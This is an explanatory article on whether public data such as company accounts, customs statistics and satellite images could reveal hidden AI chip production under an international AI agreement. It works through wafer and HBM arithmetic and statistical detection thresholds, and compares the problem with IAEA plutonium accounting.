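# Detecting undeclared AI chip production from public data: how large a hidden line would have to be

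## What chipmakers would declare and what outsiders can see

AI chips are the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Large data centres hold tens of thousands of them, and very few factories can make them. Some researchers have therefore proposed that states wishing to limit AI should start by counting chips. Each state would declare how many it had made and where, and the others would check. No such agreement is in force, but if one were, anyone could do part of the checking with *public data*, meaning whatever an outsider can lawfully read or buy, such as company accounts, customs statistics, analyst reports, news and commercial satellite images. It excludes inspections and secret intelligence.

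Public data give only rough estimates of chip output, so they would not reveal a few thousand hidden chips. They would presumably reveal a doubling of a country's output. The question is how large hidden production must be before public data contradict the declaration.

### From wafer to finished chip

Chip production starts with a *wafer*, a disc of silicon that is twelve inches across for advanced chips. A factory builds circuits on it layer by layer, using lithography machines to print each layer's pattern with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. ASML (2026) put its worldwide capacity for the standard EUV model at around 65 machines this year and planned to add 30% in 2027. According to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026), customers will still be short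 of machines in 2027 and 2028.

The finished wafer is tested and then sawn into *dies*, each a single chip without its casing. One wafer gives dozens of usable AI dies, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research group estimates the materials that go into AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of these dies. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of world capacity at about 90% for the two most relevant generations of manufacturing process, known as "5 nanometre" and "3 nanometre". TSMC manufactures to order, using designs that belong to its customers, chiefly Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

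A processor die needs fast memory close by. AI chips use *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts their shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50%, 33% and 18%, respectively (the figures are rounded).

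Packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM stacks. In TSMC's process, *CoWoS* (chip on wafer on substrate), they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries short, dense wiring between them. Packaging capacity, like chip factory capacity, is usually measured in *wafers per month*. TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI relies on trade publications such as SemiWiki and DigiTimes. The reported capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers per month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. After packaging come final assembly and a last round of tests. The first testing and cutting of a die takes one to four weeks, and the steps from the start of packaging to the finished chip take about eight more.

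Memory and packaging look like better places to search for hidden AI chips than leading-edge *logic* wafers (those that carry processors), at least while designs stay as they are. The four big American designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Phones, PCs and networking equipment compete for the same wafers, so a factory could move a small percentage of its wafers from phone processors to AI processors without changing its total output. HBM and advanced packaging go almost entirely into AI. The factory would still have to find memory stacks and packaging slots for the extra dies, and the three memory makers have effectively sold out. The HBM purchases would also be large, since HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025.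 A chip built around ordinary memory would weaken this check considerably.

### What a declaration might contain

Although the worry is about what people do with AI chips, counting them at the factory may be easier than finding where they are used. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour following the chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centres. They argue that such data centres may be hard to find and that advances in distributed training will let many small sites work together as one large one, whereas the supply chain is narrow.

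*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of a treaty along these lines. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards such systems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

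Article VI of the draft covers chip production. An international technical body would coordinate monitoring of each stage (HBM, logic dies, testing, packaging, assembly) and follow every new AI chip until its owner installed it in a declared cluster. Production would stop wherever the body could not track it. The rules for manufacturing equipment are stricter than those for chips, because a chip is useful for a few years and a factory can make chips for many more. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but a sale of equipment would need the consensus of the executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council could also cap annual output. The draft leaves much of the practical detail, including the exact definition of a production facility and the methods of monitoring it, to annexes that have not yet been written.

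Article VI does not set out a declaration for factories to submit. Article V comes closer by requiring each state to submit a register of its larger chip clusters, with the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. The first register would be due within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, with updates at least every 90 days after that. A similar *declaration* for production could be a formal statement by a state or company of how many AI chips it made and where. For each factory and each quarter, it might list the wafers processed, the working dies obtained, the HBM stacks received and the finished chips shipped, by type. It should also list the factory's machines, so that outsiders could compare them with equipment sales.

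Adding up different types of chip requires a common unit. The draft uses the *H100-equivalent* (H100e), the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which it sets at 989 trillion operations per second in a standard 16-bit number format. A chip with twice that speed counts as two H100e.

The most important declaration would have to come from Taiwan, whose diplomatic status makes it hard to include in a treaty. Scher and colleagues point to a workaround already used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

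MIRI's scheme would use inspectors and state intelligence. Public data are a weaker tool, but they cost little, and an analyst can start using them before any inspectorate exists.

### Three ways to leave chips out

The simplest way to cheat is to under-report. A chipmaker declares a factory and its machines but understates the factory's output, for example by declaring 90,000 chips when it made 100,000. The missing 10,000 are *diverted output*, meaning chips made at a known factory but left out of its declaration. Their wafers, memory and packaging came through the ordinary channels, so the evidence is likely to be in the accounts of the chipmaker, its suppliers and its customers.

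A chipmaker could also install undeclared machines inside a declared factory. The extra chips are again diverted output, but the declared capacity is now false too. An analyst checking whether the declared machines could have produced the declared chips would find no discrepancy. Sales of machines or memory might still reveal the extra production.

The declaration could also omit a whole factory. The analyst would then have no declared figure to test for that site, and would have to find it or at least show that someone is consuming machines and materials that no declared factory uses. The term *undeclared line* means chip-making machinery that nobody has declared, whether it is in a known building or a secret one.

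Nuclear inspectors learned from failure that finding secret sites is a separate job from auditing known ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the older system of nuclear safeguards, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, although all the weapons programmes concerned ended or came to light before they produced a weapon. Governments then strengthened the system, and Baker found no known major failure of the strongest version.

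It is debatable whether a secret chip factory is as feasible as a secret nuclear one. Scher and colleagues think the chip supply chain would be hard to copy in secret because so few companies can do each step. They treat China as a partial exception, which has a growing domestic supply chain and already produces some notable AI chips.

Smuggling differs from undeclared production because a smuggled chip is made in a declared factory, included in the count and sold to a lawful buyer before it is moved somewhere it should not go. The production declaration is therefore true, and an analyst who compared it with a perfect estimate of output would find no gap. The discrepancy appears after the sale, between the chips sold and the chips that registered owners can show. Scher and Thiergart likewise separate locating chips at the start, for instance at the factory, from monitoring them afterwards.

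### What outsiders can see

No regular public data series counts AI chips by factory, so analysts estimate output from a *proxy*, a visible quantity such as revenue or machine shipments.

TSMC (2026) announced its August revenue, NT$514.81 billion, on September 10, only ten days after the month ended. But TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) gives a single unaudited total for each month, which combines phone chips and AI chips. The quarterly results have more detail. TSMC (2025) attributed 23% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to the 3-nanometre process and 37% to the 5-nanometre process. Epoch AI puts the 3-nanometre revenue for that quarter at $6.64 billion and divides it by an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer to get about 332,000 wafers. An analyst must then estimate how many of those wafers carried AI processors and how many working dies each wafer gave, and every conversion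 adds error.

Customs statistics can cover a single province. In *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, published on the Korean news site iNews24, 권 (2026) reported that the investment bank Bernstein had used South Korea's regional export figures to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Samsung packages its HBM in South Chungcheong, while SK Hynix produces in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi, so the regional totals roughly separate the two companies. The estimate was published two days before either company was due to report its results.

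Chipmakers may hold chips they haven't yet sold, so an analyst who treats sales as production could wrongly accuse an honest company. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held roughly 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers, while it waited for export approval. A truthful production declaration would include those chips, but an estimate based only on sales would miss them. Nvidia's balance sheet helps because it lists raw materials, half-finished goods and finished goods separately, but it gives their value in dollars rather than the number of chips.

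Analysts' products fill some of the gaps but arrive later. Counterpoint Research published its second-quarter memory figures in September. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026), also quarterly, covers each supplier's output and processing capacity. Epoch AI combines many such inputs in a dataset that, according to its *AI chip components documentation*, dates from April 2026 and ends with the last quarter of 2025. In late November, the series still ended there.

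| Kind of data | What it measures | Who publishes it | How often | How late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory revenue | All TSMC sales in one total | TSMC | Monthly | About 10 days |
| Revenue by process | Share of wafer revenue from each generation | TSMC | Quarterly | Weeks |
| Lithography sales | Machines sold, in units; total sales in euros | ASML | Quarterly | Two to three weeks |
| Memory makers' accounts | Memory revenue, sometimes HBM separately | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Quarterly | About four weeks for the Korean firms |
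| Chip designers' accounts | Sales and inventories, in dollars | Nvidia, AMD | Quarterly | Weeks |
| Customs statistics | HBM exports by region, value and weight | South Korean authorities | Monthly | Less than four weeks |
| Memory market trackers | Revenue shares, output, capacity | Counterpoint Research, TrendForce | Quarterly | Two to three months at Counterpoint |
| Packaging estimates | CoWoS wafers per month | Trade press and analysts | Mostly year-end figures | Irregular |
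| Combined models | Wafers, packaging and HBM used by four designers | Epoch AI | Quarterly figures | About four months at release |
| Satellite images | Buildings, construction, cooling and power equipment | Commercial imaging companies | On order | Days, if the sky is clear |

The reporting delay for ASML is based on its latest results. The quarter ended on September 27, according to EconoTimes' *ASML Reports €11.66 Billion in Q3 Net Sales* (2026), and the company reported on October 14, 17 days later.

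A row in this table can stop being useful without warning. ASML's results table for the third quarter of 2025 reported net bookings of €5.4 billion, the value of new orders, which gave outsiders an early view of future capacity (ASML, 2025). ASML's table for the second quarter of 2026 does not report net bookings. Companies choose much of what they disclose beyond the legal minimum, and a government that meant to cheat could press its own companies to disclose less.

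Epoch AI's *FAQ* also lists Huawei and Cambricon, two Chinese designers, among those the dataset does not track. Whatever they take from the global supply falls into a row called "Other", along with phone makers' purchases, idle capacity, suppliers' stock and modelling errors. This row is a *residual*, the part of an estimated supply that no known user accounts for. Anything a hidden line took from the same suppliers would also be counted there, mixed in with everything else.

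## How many hidden chips would matter, and how large a line makes them

Whether public data are good enough depends on how many hidden chips an analyst needs to find. Nuclear inspectors have a standard threshold, the "significant quantity" of material that might be enough for a bomb, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI chips. The proposals and studies below use figures from 16 chips to more than a million, largely because they were written for different purposes.

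### From 16 chips to half a million

The lowest figure comes from MIRI's draft treaty, in which Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit supports two thresholds on training, the process of creating an AI model by adjusting it on large amounts of data. Both count the total arithmetic operations in a training run. The draft would ban runs above 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues set these thresholds low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they think setting them too high would be far worse than setting them too low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations and would have broken the ban.

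A 16-chip limit may suit inspectors who can enter buildings, but it is far too low a detection target for public data, because 16 H100 dies come from less than half of one wafer.

Scher and Thiergart asked whether monitoring should start at 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100e and thought the question had no conclusive answer in 2024. A practical reason to choose 10,000 is that satellites might miss anything smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100e need. A smaller number of chips could still be dangerous. The limit also matters for monitoring production, because a state that got chips past the factory count could spread them over sites below it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much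 as 5,500 American homes. A state could afford to split the chips this way even if it made training 30% more expensive.

Those 20 sites hold 100,000 H100s in total. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) uses the same number of chips to test whether a state could hide a large training run on the seabed. It estimates that a cluster of this size draws about 150 megawatts, about 70 of them for the chips themselves.

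*AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, gives a larger figure. It recommends a policy called Plan A, which would let AI development continue under supervision. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, make AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. One branch includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100e, when the world has about 200 million. The group also estimated that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, with a median of 1.5 million H100e. These are judgements about a future world, and team members had differing intuitions about them.

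### What a given number of chips can train

The time a training run takes is the number of operations divided by the cluster's speed. That speed is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the *utilisation*, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. A common assumption is 40%.

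At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 396 trillion of its possible 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 100,000 of them perform about 4 × 10^19. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes 29 days. With 10,000 chips, it takes almost ten months. The same calculation gives the other times in this table.

| H100s | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
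| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 6 days |

In March 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). In December 2026, however, it disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The right-hand column matters because 100,000 H100s running for a month, or 10,000 running for ten months, could have trained any one of those models.

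The news alarmed some people who were relying on chip controls. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the total includes the later stages of training as well as the first, and called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Plan A assumes that states can safely publish better algorithms because they monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. That assumption may not hold if a much smaller cluster is enough.

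But the disclosure does not show that 10,000 chips are enough to match the leading companies. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that it covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A hidden project without Anthropic's methods would need more chips for the same result.

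A hidden project would also need chips to test ideas before the final run, and the 10^26 figure covers only the training of the released model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times experimental computing power to the power 0.45. In this model, a hidden project with the same labour as a lawful rival but a hundredth of its experimental computing power would progress 0.01^0.45 times as fast, or about an eighth as fast. The exponents are rough, but it seems right that a hidden project can copy a known kind of model with far fewer chips than it needs to develop the next kind.

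A state that had already stolen a dangerous model, or could download one, would need chips only to run it and could skip the large training run. Scher and Thiergart note that monitors might then have to worry about much smaller amounts of computing power, and no plausible count of factory output would help detect them.

The definition of an H100e can also change the count. MIRI's draft defines it by 16-bit speed, whereas Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses 8-bit speed, at which an H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second. Older chips are about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, so both definitions give them about the same count. Nvidia's new Rubin chip is 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, according to Nesov, so it counts for 2.2 times as many H100e under Epoch AI's definition as under MIRI's. An agreement would have to specify the number format, or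 a state could more than halve its declared total by choosing the format that gives the lower count.

### Why the quantity changes each year

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year. If that rate holds, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 33,000 next year, 11,000 the year after and 3,700 the year after that. Monitoring that could only just detect a dangerous number of chips when states signed an agreement would have to detect one-ninth as many two years later.

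Algorithmic efficiency may now be improving faster than threefold a year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, in this case OpenAI's own code, after the first stage of training. It has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also reduce loss, so the effect of algorithms alone can't be read from this figure. However, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish credits algorithms with much of the recent gain in capabilities, 凤凰网 reported. He also argued that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations misses some capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. Ten thousand H100s can perform 10^25 operations in a month. If efficiency improved sixfold a year,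 about 2,800 chips could do the work of the 100,000 after two years.

A small project may not get the full gain from algorithmic improvements, because many of them do little at small scales and more as training grows. Davidson (2026) explains this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with an invented example of a technique that might save 10% at 10^20 operations but make training four times as efficient at 10^25. This would hold back someone with a few dozen chips. It would limit a project with 100,000 chips less, since that project could pass 10^25 operations in three days.

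A stronger consideration on the other side is what Scher and Thiergart call the "performance effect". Everyone can use a better algorithm, and those with the most chips still get the best models. Lawful developers are also adding chips quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI also estimated that about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025, so a hidden stock of 100,000 would have been about 0.6% of the total. At the same growth rate, it would be about 0.2% a year later. The hidden chips could then train a better model than before, but their owner would have fallen further behind the lawful developers.

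Which effect matters more depends on what the agreement is for. Plan A lets lawful computing power grow partly to keep covert projects behind, so 100,000 hidden chips might bring little strategic advantage, and the number that would matter could well be 500,000 or more. MIRI's draft would limit new training to less than 10^24 operations everywhere. Ten thousand hidden H100s could exceed that limit in three days, and the performance effect would not protect against this because no lawful rival could train anything larger. The draft would also restrict research on algorithms, which should slow the decline in the number of chips needed if the restrictions hold back the cheat's research too.

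For an agreement signed now, it seems reasonable to test whether public data could reveal 100,000 hidden H100e. That is enough to train most of this year's Claude models in a month, with time left for experiments. Ten thousand is a more cautious threshold, and a better one for a strict halt or an agreement meant to last several years. If public data could reveal hidden chips only once there were a million of them, the data would still be of some use under Plan A but very little under MIRI's draft.

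### From chips to wafers

An analyst who looks at factories needs these quantities in wafers, and the conversion starts with the size of the die. Nvidia lists the H100's die at 814 square millimetres, close to the largest that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure.

The outer 3 millimetres or so of a 300-millimetre wafer are unusable, which leaves a circle with an area of about 67,900 square millimetres. Each die takes up about 819 square millimetres, including the space the saw needs between dies. Dividing the areas gives 83 dies, but the edge of the circle would cut off some of them. A standard correction for these partial dies (π times the usable diameter, divided by the square root of twice the die area) removes about 23, leaving 60 candidate dies.

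Some dies will not work. The *yield* is the share that do, and chipmakers rarely publish it, so the 70% used here is an assumption. If defects fall at random, the chance that a die has none is e^(−AD), where A is its area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, only 44% of H100 dies would be perfect. Nvidia can sell many of the others, because the die has 144 processing units and the main version of the H100 uses only 132, so faults in the spare units do no harm. A yield of 70% is therefore plausible for a mature process, even if fewer than half the dies are flawless.

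With 60 candidate dies and a 70% yield, a wafer gives 42 working dies. Making 100,000 working dies would therefore take about 2,400 wafers, or 200 a month for a year. That is very few for a modern factory. Epoch AI's estimate for TSMC's 3-nanometre process in the third quarter of 2025 works out at about 110,000 wafers a month.

Making the same chips takes about 1,900 wafers at 90% yield, about 3,300 at 50%, and about 5,600 at 30%, which a new or struggling line might get. A line with poor yield is therefore easier to detect from its use of wafers and materials than one with good yield.

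Using smaller dies would only modestly reduce the number of wafers needed for the same computing power. About 136 dies of 400 square millimetres fit on a wafer, so 100,000 of them need about 1,050 wafers at the same yield. But a die half the size of an H100's does roughly half the work, so matching 100,000 H100s would take some 200,000 of the smaller dies and 2,100 wafers, about an eighth fewer wafers than the H100s need. Smaller dies also tend to have better yields, which would reduce the number a little more. An older manufacturing process would require more wafers because it gets less computing power from the same area. If a chip were the size of an H100 but half as fast, twice as many wafers would be needed.

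The size of the line also depends on how long the cheat is willing to wait. A line that processes 50 wafers a month would need four years to make 100,000 chips. It would be harder to spot in any one quarter, but the first chips would be ageing by the time the last ones arrived. Waiting is less of a disadvantage if better algorithms are reducing the number of chips the project needs.

Supplying the chips with memory would leave a second and larger trail of evidence. An H100 commonly has 80 gigabytes of HBM in five 16-gigabyte stacks of eight dies each, so a hundred thousand chips need half a million stacks, or four million memory dies. Each memory die is much smaller than the processor, but the 40 in an H100 together take up several times as much silicon. A state that made everything itself would therefore need a larger line for memory than for processors.

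The table assumes H100-size dies, 60 candidates per wafer, a 70% yield and no packaging losses. The monthly figures spread production evenly over one year.

| Chips | Wafers | Wafers per month | HBM stacks | HBM capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 240 | 20 | 50,000 | 0.8 million gigabytes |
| 100,000 | 2,400 | 200 | 500,000 | 8 million gigabytes |
| 500,000 | 11,900 | 1,000 | 2.5 million | 40 million gigabytes |
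| 1 million | 23,800 | 2,000 | 5 million | 80 million gigabytes |

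## From an error bar to a detection threshold

Suppose a state declares that it made 1 million AI chips last year, and an analyst working from public data estimates 1.2 million. The state may have hidden 200,000 chips. Or it may have told the truth, and the analyst may have assumed too high a yield or too low a price per wafer. To choose between these explanations, the analyst needs to know how wrong such estimates usually are.

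### Setting the alarm level

The analyst's estimate equals the true output plus an error. The simplest assumption is that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The *standard error*, σ, is their typical size, and about two-thirds of estimates fall within one σ of the truth.

The analyst subtracts the declaration from the estimate. If the state is honest, the gap is only the analyst's error, which follows a bell curve centered on zero. If the state hid H chips, the gap is H plus that error, so the curve is centered on H. Unless H is several times σ, the two curves overlap, and some gaps could easily have come from either an honest state or a cheating one.

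The analyst has to pick an *alarm level*, the gap at which to raise a question. A lower level catches more cheats but also flags more honest states. The analyst usually starts with a tolerable *false alarm rate*, α, and looks up z(α), the number of standard errors that a normally distributed error exceeds with that probability. z(α) is 1.28 for a rate of 10%, 1.645 for 5% and 2.33 for 1%. An alarm level of z(α) × σ gives the chosen rate. The test counts only positive gaps, because a state that declares too many chips is not hiding any.

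A state that hides exactly as many chips as the alarm level has an even chance of setting off the alarm, since the analyst's error is as likely to push the gap below the level as above it. For a better chance of detection, the hidden output must exceed the alarm level by enough to allow for an estimate that comes out low. If β is the acceptable chance of missing the cheat, the allowance is z(β) × σ. The *detection threshold* is therefore:

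H = (z(α) + z(β)) × σ

With 5% false alarms and 95% detection, both z values are 1.645 and the threshold is 3.29σ. A 90% interval extends 1.645σ on each side of the estimate, so someone who knows only an analyst's 90% interval can use its full width as the threshold. Half the width is the hidden output that has a 50% chance of detection.

If the declared output is 1 million chips and σ is 10% of that, or 100,000 chips, the alarm level is about 164,000 and the detection threshold is about 329,000. The gap of 200,000 in the opening example would set off the alarm. An honest declaration would produce a gap at least that large about 2% of the time.

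Hiding a smaller number of chips still carries some risk of detection. With the same σ, 200,000 hidden chips would set off the alarm 64% of the time and 100,000 would do so 26% of the time. But 10,000 would do so only 6% of the time, close to the 5% chance of a false alarm for a state that hides nothing.

The table gives the hidden output needed for detection when a state declares 1 million chips.

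| σ | 95% detection, 10% false alarms | 95% detection, 5% false alarms | 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 50% detection, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 146,000 | 164,000 | 199,000 | 237,000 | 82,000 |
| 10% | 293,000 | 329,000 | 397,000 | 474,000 | 164,000 |
| 15% | 439,000 | 493,000 | 596,000 | 710,000 | 247,000 |
| 30% | 878,000 | 987,000 | 1,191,000 | 1,421,000 | 493,000 |

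The accuracy of the estimate matters more than the false alarm rate. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% raises the threshold by about a fifth, whereas doubling σ doubles the threshold. To detect 100,000 hidden chips with 95% probability and a 5% false alarm rate, the analyst would need a σ of about 3%. For 10,000 chips, σ would have to be 0.3%.

These percentages apply to a declared output of 1 million chips. If a state declares 10 million and σ is still 10%, the threshold is 3.3 million. A fast-growing industry therefore becomes harder to check unless the estimates improve at the same pace.

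### The same test in nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors used this test long before anyone proposed counting AI chips. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. According to the IAEA Bulletin, the agency's agreements with states call for the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities". The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) sets a significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kilograms.

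Plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder are the hardest to check. The operator adds receipts to the opening stock and subtracts shipments to calculate how much plutonium should be there, then measures how much is actually there. The difference is called *material unaccounted for* (MUF). If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 7,000 and ships 6,950, it should hold 150 kilograms. If the operator finds 140, the MUF is 10 kilograms.

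Those 10 kilograms may not actually be missing, because all four measurements contain errors. Inspectors combine these errors into a standard error for the MUF and test whether the MUF is too large for measurement error to explain. The IAEA generally chooses a low false alarm rate, such as 1%, to limit how many false anomalies it has to investigate.

Lyman (2005) reports in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that the agency formerly used a threshold of 3.29 times the relative measurement error times the amount of plutonium passing through the plant between stocktakings. The chip example uses the same multiplier, 3.29σ, with the same 5% chance of a false alarm and 95% chance of detection.

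For small plants, the formula gives thresholds close to the goal. The IAEA considers a 1% measurement error achievable at plants that separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. With one stocktaking a year, a plant that separates 240 kilograms annually would have a threshold of about 8 kilograms, which just meets the goal. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that a pilot plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, made around 300 kilograms a year, which would put its threshold at about 10 kilograms.

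The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman reports that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated its detection threshold in 1990. Again assuming a 1% error and annual stocktaking, Miller got 246 kilograms of plutonium, more than 30 times the significant quantity. That figure implies that about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium would pass through the plant each year. To detect the loss of 8 kilograms in a single annual balance, the operator would have to measure that flow to within about 0.03%.

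Inspectors knew this before the plant was built. Ehinger and Johnson write that the measurements were always recognised as too insensitive to detect the diversion of one significant quantity by statistics alone. The inspectors therefore added other ways of checking that the plant operated as declared. The site has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems, about 70 surveillance camera systems, and a laboratory where inspectors can have samples analysed.

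For a time, the agency also had a looser accounting goal based on what its measurements could detect. Lyman suggests that dropping this goal may have helped conceal how poor the measurements were. If chip monitors cannot detect fewer than 300,000 hidden chips from public data, they could be similarly tempted to decide that 100,000 are harmless, but the danger depends on what the chips can do.

Chip analysts can tolerate a larger percentage error than the inspectors at Rokkasho could, which makes their task easier in one respect. Eight kilograms of plutonium was about 0.1% of that plant's annual flow, while 100,000 chips are 10% of a declared output of one million. The tolerable error is therefore about a hundred times as large, 3% instead of 0.03%.

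But the comparison fails because nuclear inspectors measure the material themselves. They weigh containers, take samples and check the operator's instruments. The closest nuclear equivalent to the chip analyst's gap is the IAEA's operator–inspector difference, which is the operator's declared value for an item minus the inspector's measurement of it. Both sides have measured the same item. An analyst using public data measures no wafers and has to infer the number of chips from revenue, prices and assumptions about yield.

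Finished chips are also easier to count than plutonium in solution. The IAEA expects no material unaccounted for (MUF) in places that hold only separate, countable items, so any gap there points to a problem such as an accounting mistake. An inspector in a chip warehouse could likewise get an exact count. Most of the uncertainty in public data comes from not having an inspector inside.

### Errors that multiply

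The worked example treated σ as a fixed 100,000 chips, but errors in chip estimates tend to grow with output, staying roughly constant as a percentage of it. An analyst might estimate output by multiplying the number of wafers by the share used for AI, the dies per wafer and the yield. If each of these four figures has an independent error of about 10%, the errors partly cancel and the result is uncertain by about 20%.

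Logarithms solve this problem by turning multiplied errors into added ones. The analyst divides the estimate by the declaration instead of subtracting, takes the natural logarithm of the ratio, and applies the earlier test to the result. With a σ of 0.1 on this scale, roughly a 10% error, the true output must be e^(3.29 × 0.1), or 1.39, times the declaration to reach the detection threshold. For a state that declared 1 million chips, that means 390,000 hidden chips, compared with 329,000 under the simple formula.

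The correction matters more for larger errors. With a σ of 0.3, the threshold is about 1.7 million hidden chips, so the table's 987,000 is far too low. The simple formula is adequate for errors of 5% and tolerable for 10%, but the logarithmic version is safer above that.

Logarithms also help when an interval is stated as a factor. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the true output lies between half and twice the estimate. On a logarithmic scale, this interval extends by the logarithm of 2 in each direction, so its full width corresponds to a factor of 4. For a 95% chance of detection with 5% false alarms, a state that declares 1 million chips would have to make 4 million. If it made 2 million, it would have an even chance of escaping notice.

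For an estimate of 1 million, the detection threshold is 3 million hidden chips. It is easy to mistakenly get 1.5 million by treating the interval as an ordinary range and taking its width, from 500,000 to 2 million.

The same result looks worse when a factory's capacity is known to be limited. If the factory can make only 1 million chips, its owner could declare 500,000 and have an even chance of going undetected. Detection would become 95% likely only if the owner declared 250,000 or fewer.

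### Bias and overconfidence

So far the errors have been centred on zero, but an analyst may make the same mistake every time. The IAEA distinguishes random error, which varies between measurements and shrinks when inspectors average many of them, from systematic error, which stays the same however often they repeat the measurement. An analyst who assumes a yield of 70% when the real figure is 78% will underestimate output by about 10% every quarter, and collecting more quarters of data will not reduce that error.

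In the example with a σ of 100,000 chips, an estimate that is always 100,000 too low raises the detection threshold from 329,000 to 429,000. A state that hides 329,000 chips would then set off the alarm only 74% of the time, instead of 95%. If the estimate is always 100,000 too high, an honest state would be falsely accused 26% of the time, instead of 5%.

Lyman describes a persistent error at a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, where powder stuck to the equipment and was missed in the normal stocktaking. The error built up for years, and by 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kilograms. The operator had an instrument for measuring the stuck powder, but its overall uncertainty was about 15%, which for 69 kilograms is about 10 kilograms, more than a significant quantity. The operator eventually spent $100 million to remove and clean the old equipment and install replacements. By November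 1996, it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kilograms.

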